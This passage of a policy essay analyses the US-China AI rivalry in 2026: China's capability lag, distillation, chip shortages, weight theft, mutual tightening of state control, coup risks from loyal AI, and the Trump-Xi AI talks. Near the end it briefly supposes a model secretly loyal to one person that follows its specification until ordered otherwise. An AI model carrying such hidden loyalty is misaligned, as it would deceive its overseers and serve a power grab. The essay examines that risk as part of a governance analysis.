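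China therefore seems to be three or four months behind the United States in general ability, but it is further behind in hacking, one of the abilities that define stage 3. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability*, reported that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a test by British and American government researchers, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. China might reach stage 2 only a few months after the United States but take longer to reach stage 3.

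All these comparisons cover only models that companies have released or announced. The leading American developers have stronger models that they keep private, so the real lag may be longer.

### What could widen or close the gap

Some of China's progress comes from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an industrial scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason China has narrowed the gap (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither account is neutral, since the first supports tighter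 American controls and the second supports China's reputation for innovation.

Distillation only works on a model that outsiders can use. If an American company reached stage 2 and kept its best automated researchers inside its own data centers, Chinese developers would have no comparable model to distill until the company released one. Their lag could then grow just as exclusive access became most valuable to the American company's leaders.

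A shortage of computing power would have a similar effect. According to ChinaTechNews, American developers use plentiful Nvidia chips to maximize performance, while Chinese developers accept somewhat lower performance in exchange for efficiency. That approach has worked well while people do most of the research. But at stage 2, the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how many chips it has, so a company with five times the chips could run roughly five times as many researchers. Better Chinese chips, or more foreign ones, would reduce China's disadvantage.

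Chinese developers can build on one another's open-weight models, which anyone can download. This helps all of them keep up with the United States and makes it hard for any one founder to pull ahead. But American companies can also study these models and adopt whatever works, while Chinese developers can't examine the leading American models in the same way. If Beijing stopped the release of China's best models, Chinese developers would reveal less to American companies but would also learn less from one another. Foreigners would also find it harder to tell how far behind China was.

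Theft could be China's fastest way to close the gap. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training method and perhaps the weights. Stolen weights would save China the months its developers would otherwise need to catch up, provided it had enough chips to run the model. If its intelligence services carried out the theft, they would have the model before DeepSeek or Alibaba did, and the officials who controlled it could begin stage 2 with access that no Chinese founder had.

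## Do the two governments push each other toward tighter control?

If Washington expects China to steal American models, it has a reason to guard American developers more closely. Officials in Beijing may conclude that those developers now work for the US government, and respond by tightening control over Chinese developers. On this view, both countries are moving toward state authority over private AI companies, and if one government took that authority, the other would take it sooner.

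### How suspicion could tighten control

The Cairo Review describes mutual misreading as the biggest danger in how the two governments treat AI. Both use soft nationalization, exercising state authority over privately owned developers through reporting, access, contracts and release controls. Each tends to see the other's version as militarization.

A cycle of tighter control could start with a step that has little to do with China. American officials might ask a company for early access to a model because they worry about hacking. Chinese officials would see only that the company and the government had grown closer. Afraid of relying on private firms in a crisis, they would demand more from their own developers, and American officials would take that as confirmation that those developers serve the Chinese army.

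According to the essay, Chinese analysts already treat the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and the Anthropic engineers inside the NSA, as proof that Washington won't let a company's values override its security claims. American analysts often describe Chinese developers as nationalized in all but name. The essay describes both readings as partly true but incomplete, because they leave out how similar the two governments' problems are.

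This is a second-hand account of Chinese opinion, but *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research that points the same way. After DeepMind's AlphaGo surpassed the best human Go players, Chinese military researchers consistently treated the abilities of DeepMind, a London company owned by Google's parent, as an extension of American state power. This suspicion existed years before Washington had much authority over developers, so it might persist even if Washington showed more restraint toward companies.

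Company leaders may add to the suspicion. The Cairo Review argues that when executives compare AI to nuclear weapons, Beijing can take this as a sign of the American government's intentions, because it assumes that the companies and the government work together. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, rejected the comparison because his company's chips are also used for video games and medical imaging. He had a commercial reason to object, since the comparison strengthens the case for limiting chip sales.

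### The order of events

| When | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | | Some DeepSeek employees have reportedly surrendered their passports |
| February 2026 | The Pentagon labels Anthropic a supply chain risk | |
| April | | The planning agency orders Meta to undo its purchase of Manus |
| May | | Legal experts propose limits on releasing advanced open models |
| Early June | An executive order asks companies for early access to models | New rules tighten control of overseas deals |
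| June 12 | The Commerce Department restricts Anthropic's models | |
| June to early July | The Commerce Department lifts those controls | Officials discuss limiting foreign access to Chinese models |
| October | | The commerce ministry proposes export controls on AI |
| November | The Commerce Department tightens limits on chips for China | |

Dates alone can't settle whether Beijing is tightening control in response to Washington. China's July talks and October draft look like responses to the American order of June 12, but The Straits Times reported on July 8 that the talks had taken place over the past month, so the first meeting may have come only days after the order, or even before it. Beijing had also blocked the Manus sale and begun limiting travel before Washington restricted any model. Those earlier steps could still be responses to American limits on chip sales to China, which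 have been in place since 2022.

The content of the measures is better evidence. A government preparing its developers for conflict would want access to their internal models and a say in what they build for the army. Beijing's 2026 measures mostly stopped people, companies and technology from leaving, which fits a fear of loss and theft better than preparation for conflict. For instance, Beijing had reason to stop an American company, Meta, from buying Manus, whatever Washington was doing to its own developers.

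China's reaction to Mythos is the best evidence for the claim. Two of the people who described the July talks said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that the model could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against China. Zhou Hongyi, who founded the Chinese security company 360, said China needed its own Mythos, though his company sells security products to the government and would profit from the alarm. But China would need its developers' best work to build such a model, so the same fear gives Beijing a reason to support them as well as supervise them.

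American controls had domestic causes too. The Pentagon wanted a supplier to drop its restrictions, and the June order followed a warning from Amazon. Officials also worried that Chinese military intelligence might get hold of Anthropic's models, but they would have feared Chinese spying even if Beijing had not controlled its own developers.

Rivalry can also loosen control. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Competition for foreign customers gives Beijing a similar reason to avoid restrictions. According to The Cairo Review, these customers are likely to prefer open Chinese models if Washington can suddenly cut off American ones. Beijing would lose that advantage if it restricted its own models too.

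The events of 2026 therefore support a weaker claim, that each government reacts more to the other's AI, and to the risk of losing its own, than to how the other treats its companies. The case for the original claim would be much stronger if Beijing demanded access to internal models soon after Washington had obtained it, and Chinese officials cited the American step as their reason.

### What Chinese officials and scholars say

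In public, Chinese officials complain more about exclusion than about American control of developers. When a reporter asked on November 16 about an AI supply chain agreement the United States had signed with nine countries, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning replied that AI is the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not divide it by ideology or form closed, exclusive circles. Three days later, Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the official Chinese account in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*. These diplomatic statements are weak evidence of why officials tighten rules at home.

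Chinese scholars have reasons for state control that don't depend on Washington. The legal experts who met in May based their proposed limits on how sensitive a model is, according to a summary in an official journal of the Supreme People's Court. Scholars of military AI, according to The Cairo Review, worry first about autonomous weapons making conflicts easier to start, then about strategic stability, and in the longer term about superintelligence. They propose stronger state governance and international rules because they don't want to rely on a private company's moral veto. If the Chinese government took this advice, it would tighten control even if the Pentagon had never argued with Anthropic.

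### Similar controls under different rulers

Even if both countries end up with private developers under state authority, their governments would face very different limits. Anthropic could take the Pentagon to court, and a newly elected president can reverse American controls, as Trump did when he revoked Biden's reporting rules. A Chinese developer can lobby for an easier rule, but it can't appeal to an independent court or wait for an opposition party to win power.

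These differences are greatest in calm periods. In April, an appeals court cited an active military conflict when it refused to suspend the Pentagon's label. A president who wants more control can point to China at any time, and an election may bring in someone who wants to keep the powers. If intense rivalry made judges and legislators more deferential to the president for several years, the American system could come to work more like the Chinese one without any change to the Constitution.

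The Chinese government also risks steering AI development too heavily, which might leave China's leader with firm control over models weaker than American ones. The US government risks intervening too late, in which case a president might suddenly gain control over the stronger American models.

### How rivalry changes who is dangerous

Leaders of American companies can use the rivalry to argue against oversight, because any rule that slows them down might help China. Companies have already made a version of this argument by telling Washington that conflicting state laws would hold them back, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*, although OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois safety bill. A chief executive in stage 2 could use the argument to delay inspectors for the few months that matter most.

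An executive who tells officials that AI will decide the contest with China can also convince them that AI is too important to leave to him. The Cairo Review makes this criticism of Anthropic, whose chief executive has argued that democracies should keep the upper hand over authoritarian rivals. Rivalry may therefore strengthen company leaders at first and then lead the government to take control from them sooner.

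Rivalry with China gives a US president an argument for merging the leading companies into one secret project, as happens in both Kastner's story and the 80,000 Hours scenario. The merger would pool chips and improve security against Chinese spies. It would also leave the president with a single supplier and no competing company to check that supplier's models. Anyone who objected could expect to be told that the delay would help China.

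Beijing has a reason to tolerate strong private firms for longer than it otherwise would, because the paradox of control is strongest while China is behind and needs inventive developers to catch up. That gives a founder like Liang Wenfeng a somewhat better chance in stage 2, though still a much smaller one than an American executive has. The rivalry mainly helps Xi. He can present obedient military AI as a defense against the United States, and colleagues who ask for joint control of it would risk looking disloyal.

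A seizure of power in one country could also threaten the other. Davidson's AXRP interview about coups suggests that the new ruler might act more aggressively abroad because, with loyal AI, he would no longer need the supporters whose consent restrains leaders today. He could start a war without persuading soldiers to fight it or voters to accept the casualties.

Nuclear weapons would still deter him, and he might be too busy securing his position at home. But the other government couldn't be sure of either. If Chinese leaders thought an American president was about to escape all domestic limits, they would have a stronger reason to speed up their own military AI and put it under one person's command. An American government would have the same reason if it thought Xi had done so first.

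### What the talks have produced

Trump and Xi have met three times since May, and AI came up each time. The Cairo Review says Mythos was the main reason a dialogue was up for discussion at the Beijing summit in May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said then that the two countries would set up a protocol for AI safety, and that this was possible only because the United States was ahead. A Commerce Department analysis put the leading Chinese model about eight months behind.

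The two governments reached their main agreement during Xi's state visit to Washington in September. They created a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The White House announced that both leaders would call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) still called it artificial intelligence.

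The governments also disagree about where the dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, insisted that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Two days after the announcement, Guo Jiakun of the Chinese foreign ministry promised further exchanges with Washington and called for a global system of AI governance with the United Nations at its center.

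In November Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release. After the leaders met in Shenzhen on November 19, he said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account mentions human control of AI but no military agreement. Neither government has explained how the pledge would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Three days before the meeting, Washington had tightened its chip controls, including for overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

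The military pledge would do little to prevent power concentration. A president or Party leader who personally commanded an army of obedient machines would satisfy it, because a human would be in control. It also covers major military operations, so it might not apply to drones used to disperse a crowd at home. The Cairo Review proposes talks on limits that would matter more here, including on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, but neither government has announced any.

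### Could the United States make a credible promise?

Patell and Guest start from a different danger, that a rival might go to war to stop the United States from gaining a decisive advantage through AI. They define this as the ability to get its way by every means of power and to keep that position indefinitely. They think such an advantage may not be possible, because a country would have to make nuclear retaliation bearable, but rivals might act on the fear alone. They therefore examine how Washington could show restraint, meaning that it would not threaten another country's survival even if AI made that easy.

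One method is to attach a penalty to breaking a promise. A president could publicly vow to respect other countries' sovereignty, and he would lose credibility if he broke his word. The vow reassures a rival only if the penalty is larger than what an aggressive government would gain by breaking it. World dominance might matter far more to such a government than its reputation, and American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem, because AI would increase the gains from breaking the promise after the government had made it.

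Intentions can also change. A new president may want different things, or the same president may grow more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. The extreme case is a coup. To trust a promise from a president who answers to Congress, Chinese leaders would have to believe it would still bind someone who had seized power and no longer did.

Another method, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, is to make the attack very difficult or impossible. This doesn't rely on anyone's good faith, but the strongest versions need technology that doesn't exist yet. Nearer-term options include writing respect for sovereignty into the specifications for how a model should behave, and changing the government's rules on war powers and who may use the most secret systems.

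Partial reassurance could still help, because the danger a rival sees depends on several uncertain things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese leaders see a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would then get it, and a 50% chance that the United States would use that advantage to destroy their state. They would put the overall chance of destruction at 12.5%. If American restraint reduced the last figure to 20%, the overall chance would fall to 5%, which might be low enough to make a preventive war look foolish.

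Several of these measures would also restrain a president at home. If Congress had to approve certain uses of military AI, or several officials had to authorize access to the strongest models, one person would find it harder to use these systems against Americans. Promises about a model's specifications are weaker protection, since a model secretly loyal to someone could follow its specifications until that person ordered otherwise. China would also have trouble making such promises believable, because no court or legislature there could hold Xi to them.
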